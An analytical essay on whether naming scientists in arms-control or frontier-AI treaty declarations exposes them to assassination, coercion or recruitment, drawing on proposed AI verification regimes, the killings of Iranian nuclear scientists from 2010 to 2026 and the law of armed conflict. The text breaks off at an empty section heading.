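# Security risks to scientists named on weapons or AI personnel lists

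## Why inspectors want names and how a list could put people at risk

States that agree to limit a weapon or a dangerous technology usually want to check on one another. Commonly, each state describes in writing what it has, and inspectors visit the sites, read the records and talk to the staff. Most of what states describe is physical, such as reactors, chemical plants and missiles. But inspectors also take an interest in the people who know how to run the equipment, because it is of little use without them. Since 2025 researchers have proposed international agreements to limit frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day), and some proposals would have inspectors keep track of individual scientists and engineers.

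People other than inspectors could use a record of who can build something dangerous to decide whom to kill, threaten or hire away. Assassins have killed Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, and Iraq's government pressured its weapons scientists when UN inspectors asked to interview them. These cases do not show how much danger a treaty record would add, since hostile governments have other ways to identify key people.

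### What inspectors do with a declaration

An *inspectorate* is a body that checks compliance with an agreement. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The *host state* is the state whose people and sites are inspected, and a *declaration* is its written statement to the inspectorate. A *personnel declaration* describes the people who do, or could do, a regulated kind of work. It is a *named declaration* if it identifies each individual, and a *role-level declaration* if it gives only posts, skills and numbers of people ("forty engineers who run large training jobs"). A *covered person* is anyone whose role or skill brings them within either type of declaration.

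Declarations are a useful starting point for inspectors even though a cheating state can lie in them, according to Harack, Trager and colleagues in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by a large Oxford-led group. A government can open one research team's records and give a convincing account of its work, but it has no comparable way to show that a second, secret team does not exist. A declaration commits the state to a finite number of concrete claims. Inspectors can test those claims, then look elsewhere for whatever the state left out.

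Names help with both jobs. If inspectors know only that a laboratory employs forty engineers, they must interview whomever the management sends, but with names they can choose whom to interview and ask about an engineer who left last spring. Names also help inspectors notice when people disappear from the field. Suppose twenty specialists resign from four companies within a few months, stop publishing, and never turn up at a new employer. Headcounts would show only ordinary turnover at each company, while a named record would show that twenty people were missing, which is roughly what the early staffing of a secret project would look like from outside. Inspectors can also use names to compare sources, because the same person may appear in a payroll, a door log, a list of authors and a colleague's interview.

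Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests a related cross-check in which five or more employees from different divisions of a company each sign a statement that no banned research is under way. He concedes that this would fail against a highly competent cheater. He also says that watching people will become less useful. While humans do most of the research, the number worth watching is finite (estimates run from thousands to tens of millions, depending on who is counted). Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a secret project needs only computing hardware, and a personnel record loses much of its use to inspectors, though the names would still be on file.

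### What the AI proposals ask for

The main text is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the computation anyone may use to train an AI model and bans research that moves toward AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.

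Article IX would require each state to set up an agency that stays in contact with people working near the banned topics and can penalise those who break the ban. The United States and China would interview researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on adjacent ones, and the researcher's home state could oversee the interview to guard against misconduct. The article also provides for monitoring those researchers' employment status, and one published version adds their whereabouts. Auditors would work inside selected high-risk organisations.

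Article IX does not mention a list, but it implies a named declaration or an equivalent, because following a person's employment from year to year requires a record of who that person is.

Under Article IX of the draft treaty, findings go to the governing council in reports that keep sensitive information confidential as far as possible. But Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, including registers and declarations, to the United States and China, and says that the body "does not filter or withhold" information from them. Scher and colleagues think neither country would sign unless it could do its own analysis, which is plausible. The treaty may therefore protect a covered person in Shanghai from a leak to the press, but it does not stop the American government from reading her entry. An engineer in San Francisco is in the same position with respect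 to Beijing. The draft makes it a violation to disclose a whistleblower's identity without authority, but researchers who merely appear in the record are covered only by a general duty of care over confidential information.

The draft also allows force as a last resort against a state that tries to build superintelligence. The measures it lists concern hardware, facilities and other assets. The list does not mention people, but it is open-ended.

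In his later paper, Scher is more explicit about declarations. Organisations and individuals likely to carry out banned research would declare themselves to the verification authorities and then accept monitoring, which might include software on their work devices or a ban on personal phones at work. He warns that without adequate safeguards, these mechanisms could be used for political repression or leak security information.

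The treaty is only a proposal, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist. No agreement now in force appears to oblige a state to give inspectors a list of its own scientists. The precedents the MIRI team cites are looser. IAEA inspectors may interview operators when they visit a site to look for undeclared nuclear material, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a facility's staff. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, had good reason to know who former Soviet nuclear researchers were, but it worked by keeping them employed in peaceful work. The UN Security Council came closest in 2002, when Resolution 1441 entitled inspectors to the names of everyone associated with Iraq's weapons programmes. But the Council imposed that duty on Iraq, whereas two great powers would have to accept it voluntarily.

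### Doubts about monitoring people

Harack and colleagues think that monitoring the relevant people is "likely infeasible", again mainly because of the burden of proof. Even if a state let AI systems watch every declared scientist around the clock, it would still have to show that nobody else could break the agreement. Aaron Scher, who led the MIRI draft, is one of the report's many coauthors, but the report notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

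A second problem is a state's power over its own citizens. It can show inspectors a good personnel policy while secretly running loyalty tests and making threats. It can also keep anyone who saw a violation out of interviews and send people it trusts instead. Harack and colleagues consider an extreme case in which each insider travels to a neutral site and sends a single bit indicating whether there is a violation. A system combines these bits before any government sees the total. Even then, they argue, the state could threaten insiders or their families beforehand, or hide the project that breaks the rules from everyone in the scheme.

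The information itself is also a danger. Where someone in an important post lives or works may be a security matter, and a system with full access to the activities of key staff would attract every capable spy agency. They think it is better to count chips, because listing all the world's cutting-edge AI hardware, though hard, is far easier than listing everyone who could know a given fact.

These arguments apply to a plain list of names to different degrees. The argument about completeness shows that a clean list proves little, but inspectors may still gain from being able to choose whom they interview. The argument about breaches applies only in part, because it concerns continuous surveillance, which would produce a far richer record than a name and an employer. The argument about intimidation seems the hardest to escape, because a shorter or better-guarded list would not reduce the host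 state's power over its people. Harack and colleagues allow that interviews may be enough where little is at stake, but the stakes are high in an agreement between rivals over the most powerful AI systems.

### The transparency–security tradeoff

Behind several of these doubts lies a more general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that agreements fail mainly because the access needed to show that a state is keeping its word also exposes things its rivals could use against it. They call this the transparency–security tradeoff, and they model it with two states. B might arm in secret. A wants to be sure that it does not. In any period, a secret effort by B succeeds with probability λ, and A detects the effort with probability τ, which rises as B opens itself to inspection. B has no reason to cheat in secret so long as

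δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side of the inequality is what B risks by cheating. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. B would lose its reward from that surplus if the attempt succeeds, because everyone then sees the new weapons, or if it fails and A notices. The right side is B's temptation to cheat, which is G, the advantage of having new weapons over being caught and punished, minus k, the cost of the attempt. The factor δ discounts the future. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, and A has to look more closely if B could arm faster or would gain more from arming.

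There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which A learns so much about B's weak points that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to honour the deal. Inspections can support an agreement only if the minimum openness required is below this maximum. In the model, some level of inspection would always work if access revealed only whether B was complying. The problem arises when access can also expose other secrets kept close to what is being inspected.

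People know many secrets, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspection teams may include spies who recruit sources or gather intelligence for strikes. In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors could not question its staff about the first job without learning about the second. Better technology does not always help, because tools that improve monitoring can also improve espionage, as *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out. Asking narrower questions sometimes helps. For the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, American negotiators gave up their demand for inspections anywhere at any time and devised a sensor for one factory. It showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type and revealed no technical details of the others. A role-level declaration is a similar attempt to tell inspectors what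 they need to know about personnel without exposing other secrets.

Coe and Vaynman's model considers only the security of states. A government might reasonably judge that losing three engineers would not shift the balance of power, and so accept a declaration that names them. Both of the model's conditions would hold, but the engineers would still be in danger.

### Four harms and four kinds of list

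Killing is the most obvious harm, but a name is rarely enough for a killer, who also needs to know where the victim will be. A foreign state that wants to coerce a scientist needs leverage, such as relatives within its reach or a planned trip abroad. The host state already knows who its scientists are, but an inspection shows it whom the inspectors want to interview, and it can then pressure that person beforehand or punish them afterward. Recruitment seems milder, and for some people it is a way out. Scher and colleagues mention a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists. But a scientist who secretly works for a foreign service while still at home risks a treason charge.

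The lists differ in who compiles them and who can read them. A declaration to inspectors comes from the host state, so an outsider who obtains it can treat it as authoritative. A *public designation list*, such as the annexes to the Security Council's resolutions on Iran, publicly names people under sanctions. Intelligence agencies keep their own files, with or without a treaty, and these may hold far more than names. Private persons can also compile a list from papers, staff pages and social media, which is easy to do for AI. The MIRI team counted 2,708 names in the author and contributor lists of just six AI models or model families, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, while Anthropic and xAI published too little to count. Any of these lists becomes a *target list* once someone uses it to choose whom to kill, threaten or recruit.

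### Estimating the added risk

The danger that a declaration creates beyond what hostile parties could do with what they already know is its *added risk*. For one person, one hostile party and one type of harm, it is the product of three numbers:

added risk = q × n × a

Here q is the chance that the hostile party obtains the list. If it does, n is the chance that it learns something new from the person's entry, such as a name, an address, or official confirmation of a guess. If it learns something new, a is the chance of harm once it knows minus the chance if it had never found out. Each number is conditional on the one before, so multiplying them does not assume that they are independent. In principle a could be negative, if attacking someone protected by a treaty had worse political consequences.

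The table covers the risk of assassination by one foreign service over ten years, assuming the service has a one in five chance of obtaining the list. All its figures are illustrative.

| Covered person | q | n | a | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous head of a laboratory | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vital engineer unknown outside the company | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.01 | about 1 in 830 |
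| Ordinary member of a large team | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0005 | 1 in 12,500 |

The famous scientist gains little from secrecy because the service already knew about her. The ordinary team member was unknown, but few assassins would target him. Most of the added risk falls on the engineer, who is worth attacking and whom the service might not have found without the list. If the agreement itself gives the list to the hostile state, as Article X of the MIRI draft would between Washington and Beijing, q becomes 1 and the engineer's figure rises to about 1 in 170.

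Confidential handling lowers q, and leaving out names is meant to lower n. Shortening the list protects everyone it drops, but it may raise both n and a for those who remain. An attacker would learn very little about any one person from a stolen register of 50,000 AI workers, whereas a register of 150 would show exactly whom the host state considers hard to replace.

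## The killings of Iranian scientists from 2010 to 2026

Between January 2010 and June 2025, attackers killed at least sixteen scientists and engineers linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The first five died in separate attacks that no government admitted carrying out. The other eleven died during a twelve-day war in June 2025, and Israel published their names. More scientists died in the war that began in February 2026, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

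### Covert killings, 2010 to 2020

On 12 January 2010, a remote-controlled bomb on a motorcycle killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor at Tehran University, as he was leaving home for work. According to The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, Iran's government called him a nuclear scientist but said he did not work for the Atomic Energy Organization, which runs Iran's nuclear sites. *Academic assassinations are a threat to global science* (Qaiumzadeh, 2025) notes that he had also represented Iran at SESAME, a Middle Eastern research project that includes Israel.

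Iranian records that Israeli agents stole from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 suggest that Alimohammadi had other work as well. *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*, a July 2025 study by the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, quotes minutes of meetings in August and September 2003. The leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons project of the early 2000s, were discussing how to shrink it and hide what remained. Alimohammadi told them that neutron research had to stay secret because they had no innocent explanation for it.

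Two others who spoke at those meetings were attacked on 29 November 2010. A bomb killed Majid Shahriari, a nuclear engineer at Shahid Beheshti University in Tehran, in his car on the way to work. Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, a physicist who advised the Defence Ministry and knew how to separate isotopes, survived a second bomb that injured him and his wife. He headed the Atomic Energy Organization from 2011 to 2013.

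On 23 July 2011 two gunmen on a motorcycle shot dead Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer at a national security research facility. State media first mistook him for a physics professor with a similar name, then called him an electronics student. A deputy minister denied that Rezaeinejad had any part in the nuclear programme, but a foreign official and a former UN nuclear inspector said he had worked on high-voltage switches of the kind that set off the explosives in a warhead. On 11 January 2012 a magnetic bomb attached to a car killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a chemical engineering graduate, and his driver. Iran described Ahmadi Roshan as a supervisor at the Natanz uranium enrichment plant.

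The next killing came almost nine years later, on 27 November 2020, when attackers ambushed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh on a road about forty miles east of Tehran, apparently with a remote-controlled machine gun. He had led the Amad Plan and later ran the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND), a Defence Ministry body that Western analysts regard as Amad's successor.

Iran blamed Israel for all five deaths and sometimes the United States as well. Israel did not claim responsibility, though a senior American official told CNN that Israel had killed Fakhrizadeh. The Institute for Science and International Security counts six killings before 2025, not five, but does not list them. The sixth may be Ardeshir Hosseinpour, a nuclear physicist who died in 2007. Qaiumzadeh says many people attribute his death to poisoning or radiation.

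How the attackers chose these men is mostly guesswork. In October 2017 an Iranian court sentenced a man to death for allegedly giving Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, information on thirty key figures in research, military and nuclear work, including Alimohammadi and Shahriari. Verdicts in Iranian spy trials are weak evidence, but if this one was right, an insider gave Mossad something close to a target list, and no inspectorate was involved.

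### How Israel chose its targets in June 2025

Much more is known about the next campaign, because Israeli officials talked about it afterwards. *Killing the 'brain trust'* (Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues, 2026), a joint investigation by *The Washington Post* and the American television programme *Frontline*, describes the planning using interviews with current and former officials from several countries. Israeli analysts listed the 100 most important nuclear scientists in Iran and cut the list to about a dozen. They then drew on decades of espionage to build a dossier on each man's work, movements and home.

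An Israeli commander who helped plan the killings gave the same account on camera, with his face hidden, in PBS Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026). His team mapped roughly 100 scientists, analysed them at length and chose the most valuable targets. In a second phase, they developed the means to find and hit each one "up to the level of an apartment in Tehran". He said they chose people over buildings because knowledge is the core asset of any weapons programme.

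Both phases took a lot of work. The Israeli military said that dozens of intelligence researchers had tracked the scientists in a secret project lasting years, according to Kataeb's *Israel Names Nine Nuclear Scientists Killed in Targeted Strikes on Iran*. *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, an essay in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, dates the final selection to November 2024, followed by months of watching addresses and daily routines. A stolen personnel declaration might have shortened the first stage, and if it marked who was hard to replace, it would also have helped narrow the list. It would have been little help with the surveillance unless it gave home addresses.

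The men on the short list were old for their profession. The Institute for Science and International Security found that their average age was 60 and that nine of the eleven whom Israel named had worked on the Amad Plan. All eleven had some tie to SPND, and at least six had been senior managers there. Six knew about explosives or the systems that detonate them at many points at once, and four knew about neutron initiators, the devices that start a chain reaction. Ten also held university posts, five of them at Shahid Beheshti University. An expert who spoke to the *Post*'s reporters guessed that Israel had passed over younger people because it wanted to destroy the group that founded the field.

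The evidence of weapons work is stronger for some of the eleven than for others. Stolen minutes show that several attended Amad meetings. For others, such as the reactor physicist Abdolhamid Minouchehr, the evidence comes largely from unnamed Western officials who spoke to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with hawkish views on Iran. Mohammad Eslami, who heads the Atomic Energy Organization, told PBS Frontline that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for his organisation. Even if that is true, they could have worked for SPND, which belongs to a different ministry.

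### The strikes and the people nearby

The strikes began at about 3:21 a.m. on 13 June 2025. Israeli planners had named the operation Narnia because many of their colleagues thought it a fantasy. A senior Israeli official told reporters that the scientists had to die at the same moment so that none could be warned. Earlier attackers had struck scientists on their way to work, so the men apparently thought they were safe at home. But Mekhennet and colleagues put Abbasi-Davani's death about two hours after the first strikes. The Israeli military announced the next day that it had killed nine scientists (IDF, 2025).

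Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a physicist and university president whom the stolen records place in the Amad leadership, lived on the sixth floor of a block for academics. The munition that killed him had the force of a roughly 500-pound bomb and also killed ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby. A neighbour who lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson told PBS Frontline that he had known Tehranchi as a physicist and a university chancellor. A relative of the neighbour said they had no idea Tehranchi was important to the government.

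Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist who ran a group within SPND, was out when a missile hit his Tehran flat on 13 June and killed his 17-year-old son. On 24 June, the last day of the war, a second strike killed Sedighi Saber in Gilan province, about 200 miles from the capital, where relatives had gathered to mourn the boy. Mekhennet and colleagues verified 15 civilian deaths there, four of them minors. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, also lists 15 dead, but it includes Sedighi Saber and marks his civilian status as "contested".

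Mekhennet and colleagues and Bellingcat's open-source investigators verified 71 civilian casualties across five strikes aimed at scientists. L'Orient Today's summary of the investigation, *'Unprecedented operation'*, gives the figure as 71 civilian deaths. That may be correct, since the investigators relied partly on death notices and cemetery records. But "casualties" usually includes the wounded, and the deaths they itemise in the two worst strikes total 25. An Israeli intelligence officer told them that limiting such harm was a major concern in the planning, but these strikes killed more bystanders than scientists. A named declaration can therefore endanger people it doesn't name, who may not know what their neighbour does.

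### Why the death counts differ

Published counts of the scientists killed in June 2025 range from nine to more than thirty. The number depends mostly on who did the counting and whom they considered a scientist.

The IDF's list of people whom Israel says it meant to kill grew from nine names on 14 June to eleven. Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025) reports that Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press on 23 June that the strikes had killed at least 14 physicists and nuclear engineers. Sedighi Saber was still alive that day, so at most ten of the eleven people on the IDF's list were dead. If Zarka's number was right, it included at least four people whom the military never listed.

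The Institute for Science and International Security reaches its count of 19 by adding eight people named in Iranian media reports to the IDF's eleven. Its researchers could not link any of the eight to SPND or Amad. One was an antenna specialist, one was married to a man on the IDF list, and one, who worked on AI, died after an explosion in a building opposite his home. The researchers could not confirm the identity of another. Some press reports named an international relations scholar, while a government letter named a 33-year-old engineer with a similar surname. Other names emerged late. Aziz reported in *Iran Confirms Nuclear Scientist's Death Days After Ceasefire* that a Tehran university announced the death of Soleiman Soleimani, a chemical engineer, only after the fighting had stopped.

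The figure of more than thirty comes from an August 2025 article in *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper. Ynet's *'Dead men walking'*, an Israeli summary of that article, calls them all victims of assassination but does not name them, so nobody can check the total. The total may include people whose work had little to do with weapons, because the summary mentions researchers in radiopharmaceuticals. The eleven are a better starting point for judging how dangerous a target list can be, since the larger totals include people who died because of where they were.

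### The war of 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The first hour of bombing killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and later strikes killed much of the political and military elite, according to AFP's *The Iranian leaders killed in Israeli-US war* (2026). In June, Washington and Tehran announced a deal to halt the war, but it did not hold for long. Iran's Health Ministry said American attacks killed 50 people between 6 and 18 July, according to Press TV's *Iran says 50 killed, more than 500 injured in recent US attacks* (2026).

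Much less information is available about scientists killed in 2026 than about those killed in 2025. In April 2026 Fox News reported the death of Hossein Jabal Amelian, the head of SPND. It dated his death to 2026 but attributed it to two operations, one of them the 2025 campaign. It also quoted Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, who said that "many key scientists" in suspected weapons work had died in 2025 and 2026 but did not separate the two years. The other named death is that of Mahsa Taheri, a 32-year-old missile scientist. Press TV, from Iran's state broadcaster, reported in *32-year-old Iranian scientist who was identified by DNA 10 days after martyrdom* (2026) that her body had to be identified by DNA ten days after a strike.

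This brings the number of named dead to two, one the head of a research organisation and the other known through state media. Lamson's remark suggests that more were killed. Neither Israel nor Iran seems to have issued a list for 2026 like the one the IDF published in 2025.

Bombs also hit places where scientists work. *Researchers express 'grave concern' over attacks on Iranian institutions and science* (Banks, 2026) lists Isfahan University of Technology, Sharif University of Technology and the Pasteur Institute of Iran among those hit. According to Lamson, strikes since 2024 have hit at least eleven sites linked to weapons work, including several research universities. An attacker needs only a laboratory's location to bomb it, so keeping every personnel record secret would not reduce this part of the danger to Iranian scientists.

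### Pressure on the survivors

Most of the 100 people on the original Israeli list were not killed in June 2025, but Israel also used the list to issue warnings. During the war it warned a far larger group of scientists than it attacked, over social media, that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. It also offered rewards and safety to informants. The Institute for Science and International Security interprets this as an attempt to stop Iran from recruiting replacements, because any scientist who joined a secret project would have to consider that a colleague might be an informant. In his interview, Zarka similarly predicted that people asked to join a future Iranian weapons programme would "think twice about it".

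Pavel Podvig, an analyst of nuclear forces in Geneva, also thought the killings might have been meant to frighten others away. He asked where a state that adopts this method would stop, and whether physics students would be next.

Iran responded by moving most of the surviving scientists and their families to safe houses in Tehran or villas on the northern coast, according to Ynet's summary of the *Telegraph* article. These scientists no longer teach, and Iran has filled their university posts with people who have no connection to the nuclear programme. Several agencies now share the job of protecting them, which used to belong to one Revolutionary Guard unit. Officials asked each scientist whether he still trusted his bodyguards, and replaced the guards of those who said no. *The Telegraph* had seen the names of more than fifteen of the survivors on an Israeli list of roughly 100. Israeli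 experts told the newspaper that a new generation had already taken over the roles of those killed, and described these successors as "dead men walking". Ronen Solomon, an Israeli analyst, said that the remaining scientists were adapting Shahab-3 missiles to carry nuclear warheads, which in his view made them equally strategic targets.

These measures would make an inspectorate's work harder. Specialists who leave their posts, stop teaching and drop out of sight look much like the early staff of a secret project. After a wave of killings, a host state has good reason to hide its experts, and inspectors may be unable to tell whether it is protecting them or concealing a project. A scientist living under guard also cannot speak freely in an interview.

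Iranian nuclear scientists faced threats from their own government before they faced them from abroad. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the historian Abbas Milani wrote that Iran's government had intimidated and imprisoned its nuclear scientists over four decades. In their article, which the Stanford research centre CISAC outlines in *Hecker & Milani*, they condemn threats from any source. They also argue that killing these experts makes nuclear war harder to prevent, because reducing the risk depends on scientists who can work across borders.

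Foreign attacks can make the domestic pressure worse. In August 2025 Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, a nuclear scientist whom it accused of passing information to Israel and helping it kill his colleagues. Whether or not he was guilty, his case shows the danger a leak poses to people who had access to the names. If a personnel declaration reached an enemy, the officials who compiled it and the scientists listed in it would be obvious suspects.

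### Civilians or lawful targets

Lawyers disagree about whether Israel was entitled to kill these people. In wartime a state may attack members of the enemy's armed forces, including scientists in uniform, at almost any time and whatever their duties. It may not attack civilians except "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", in the words of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Neither Israel nor Iran is a party to the protocol, but most lawyers treat the core of the rule as binding on every state.

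Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, applied the rule to Iran five days into the 2025 war, in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He used 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under which a civilian takes a direct part in hostilities only if their act passes all three of its tests.

The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. Schmitt thinks building a nuclear weapon easily meets this requirement, because merely possessing one would limit what the enemy dares to do. The act must also be designed to help one side and hurt the other. Research that happens to be useful for a bomb fails this test, and so does the work of someone wholly unaware of its purpose. But a scientist whom the state forces to work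 on a bomb can still be a lawful target.

Most of the argument is about the remaining test, direct causation. The ICRC requires the harm to follow in a single causal step, and says scientific research and weapons design normally fall short. Schmitt, one of the experts the ICRC consulted, recalls that they agreed workers in a munitions factory keep their protection. They disagreed about people who assemble roadside bombs close to where fighters will plant them. According to a footnote in the guidance, the experts generally regarded civilian scientists as protected, but some had doubts about extreme cases, such as those of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War, in which one person's knowledge might decide the outcome of the war.

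Schmitt would ask how indispensable a person's work is to the use of force. He leans towards finding the Israeli strikes lawful by that standard, though he says he lacks the facts to be sure. Hays Parks, an American military lawyer, went further and wrote that some civilian scientists are civilians "in name and garb only".

Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann argue the opposite in *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025). They hold that scientists in research and development remain civilians and that deliberately killing them is a war crime. They describe the American position, which treats key weapons scientists as "quasi-combatants", as a minority view against an overwhelming consensus. Schmitt recalls a fair amount of support in the ICRC meetings for the argument that nuclear weapons are different. Both accounts can be right if most experts accepted the general rule but a good number doubted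 that it held in extreme cases such as nuclear weapons.

The ICRC's reading seems closer to the ordinary meaning of taking a direct part in hostilities. But a scientist assessing her own safety has to consider how the states able to attack her interpret the phrase, and the United States interprets it more broadly.

An article in *JUSTICE*, a journal for Jewish lawyers, defends the strikes on the ground that SPND's scientists had exceptional expertise and were using it specifically to deploy nuclear weapons against Israel. But Mekhennet and colleagues report that neither the CIA nor Mossad believed Iran had begun building a bomb. The CIA thought that SPND researchers were looking for faster ways to build one in case Khamenei lifted his ban. Such research is much further from hostilities than assembling a warhead, since Khamenei might never have chosen to use it.

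Military membership could settle whether some of the scientists were lawful targets, regardless of their research. Dumont and Budelmann accept that Fakhrizadeh may have done his research as a member of the armed forces or a similar body, but they see no confirmation of that for the scientists killed in 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security repeats one report that Sedighi Saber was a senior Revolutionary Guard officer, and another that Minouchehr belonged to the armed forces. If those reports are true, Israel could lawfully target both men in wartime, but it would still have had to weigh the expected harm to families and neighbours.

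### Before a war starts

The killings of 2010 to 2020 took place on city streets and country roads, mostly far from any fighting. The exception for civilians who take part in hostilities applies only in armed conflict. Outside it, human rights law forbids arbitrary killing and allows lethal force only against an imminent threat to life. Ahmadi Roshan could hardly have posed such a threat while driving through northern Tehran. The UN Charter also bars states from using force on one another's territory except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority.

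A scientist named in an arms control agreement could lose this protection without warning. Dumont and Budelmann note that the law of war applied from the first Israeli strike on 13 June at the latest, since a first shot is enough to trigger it. Israel and Iran had also exchanged missile fire in 2024, so lawyers could argue for an earlier date. A state that opens a war by killing scientists can therefore ask for those killings to be judged by wartime rules. It is still responsible for starting the war. Lawyers writing for Just Security about the 2026 strikes on Iran's leaders stress that choosing a lawful target does not make an unlawful resort to force lawful.

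### A declaration as evidence

A government that kills a scientist usually wants to justify it afterwards, and evidence from the victim's own side is especially persuasive. When the IDF announced the first nine deaths, it published a photograph of Tehranchi at what it called a nuclear experiment and a video of Abbasi-Davani discussing Iran's ability to build weapons. Outside analysts now use the stolen Amad minutes in the same way. A statement of a scientist's role signed by the host state would be clearer evidence than any of these.

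To decide whether a scientist is a lawful target, Schmitt would want to know whether the person belongs to an established weapons programme, what they do there, how critical that work is, and whether they understand its purpose. A detailed named declaration could provide all of this information, and an entry giving a military employer or rank might make it unnecessary. Schmitt would also want to know how close the programme was to a usable weapon, which the declaration could not show.

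A declaration would matter most in doubtful cases. Under the ICRC's guidance, an attacker who is unsure whether a civilian is protected should presume that they are. Schmitt has argued since 2005 that doubtful cases should be treated as direct participation, partly to encourage civilians to stay away from the fighting. An official record could remove the doubt that protects someone under the ICRC's approach, while under Schmitt's it would confirm what the attacker already assumed.

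Even observers with no stake in the killing use this kind of information. Airwars recorded Sedighi Saber's status as contested because of his work on explosives and weapons. Iran itself had identified one of the scientists Israel later killed. According to the Associated Press, it told the IAEA in 2011 that Asghar Hashemitabar, one of the eleven on the IDF's list, worked in its nuclear programme, but refused to let inspectors question him. Nothing suggests that Israel relied on Iran's statement to find him or to justify killing him.

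The same kind of record could help a covered person. An entry recording that an engineer does permitted work at a civilian company, under inspection, is evidence against the claim that she is building a weapon. An agreement could also provide that no entry is an admission of a military role. Her family and government could cite that, though it would not bind a state outside the agreement and might not restrain a member state once war had begun.

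Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, and Iran threatened other firms. A second post on Völkerrechtsblog then discussed whether a technology company's employees could become lawful targets. It used Palantir, an American data analysis company, as its example because more is publicly known about that firm's part in the war.

An AI researcher's legal protection from attack would depend largely on what the list entry recorded. Skill alone should not remove that protection, since being able to build a dangerous system is not the same as building one for use against an enemy. But the doubts in the ICRC's footnote concern people whose exceptional expertise might decide a war, and a register of the few engineers who could build the most capable AI systems would describe its members in nearly those terms.

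## Whether public lists led attackers to their victims

Several of the Iranian scientists who died in these attacks had been on public lists for years. The UN Security Council sanctioned two of them in 2007, and the United States named others between 2008 and 2025. Iranian officials have argued since 2011 that this kind of publicity made their scientists targets for killing. If they are right, there is a high chance (*n*) that a list gives a hostile party new information about a person. The dates of the listings and attacks are mostly evidence against their claim. But sanctions lists are a poor substitute for a treaty record, because the governments that write them can name only people they have already found.

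### The victims and the lists

The table covers sixteen men: the four killed between 2010 and 2012, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, and the eleven whom the IDF named in 2025. The UN Security Council first named individuals in the annex to *Resolution 1737* (2006). It added more in March 2007 with Resolution 1747, whose text is in the United Nations' *Security Council Toughens Sanctions Against Iran, Adds Arms Embargo* (2007). The list eventually included 43 people.

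| Person | Attack | UN list | US list | First listing to attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masoud Alimohammadi | January 2010 | no | none found | – |
| Majid Shahriari | November 2010 | no | none found | – |
| Darioush Rezaeinejad | July 2011 | no | none found | – |
| Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan | January 2012 | no | none found | – |
| Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | November 2020 | March 2007 | July 2008 | 13 years 8 months |
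| Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani | November 2010 (survived) and June 2025 | March 2007 | 2012 | 3 years 8 months, then 18 years |
| Mansour Asgari | June 2025 | no | March 2019 | 6 years |
| Akbar Motalebizadeh | June 2025 | no | March 2019 | 6 years |
| Saeed Borji | June 2025 | no | March 2019 | 6 years |
| Asghar Hashemitabar | June 2025 | no | March 2019 | 6 years |
| Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi | June 2025 | no | March 2020 | 5 years |
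| Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber | June 2025 | no | May 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Ali Bakouei | June 2025 | no | none found | – |
| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | June 2025 | no | none found | – |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | June 2025 | no | none found | – |
| Amir Hossein Feghhi | June 2025 | no | none found | – |

Sources disagree about when the United States first listed Tehranchi. The Institute for Science and International Security says the US Treasury sanctioned him in 2019, but he is not among the fourteen people in that year's March announcement, reprinted in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Nuclear Program*. He appears a year later, as "Mehdi Teranchi", among five scientists the Commerce Department placed under export restrictions. Pompeo's *Constraining Iranian Nuclear Scientists* (2020) gives his birth year as 1956, while the Institute gives 1965.

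The IAEA's November 2011 report named only one scientist, Fakhrizadeh. Eight of the sixteen men were on a UN or American list when they died. The other eight were on neither, so these lists did not lead the attackers to them.

### The designation of Sedighi Saber

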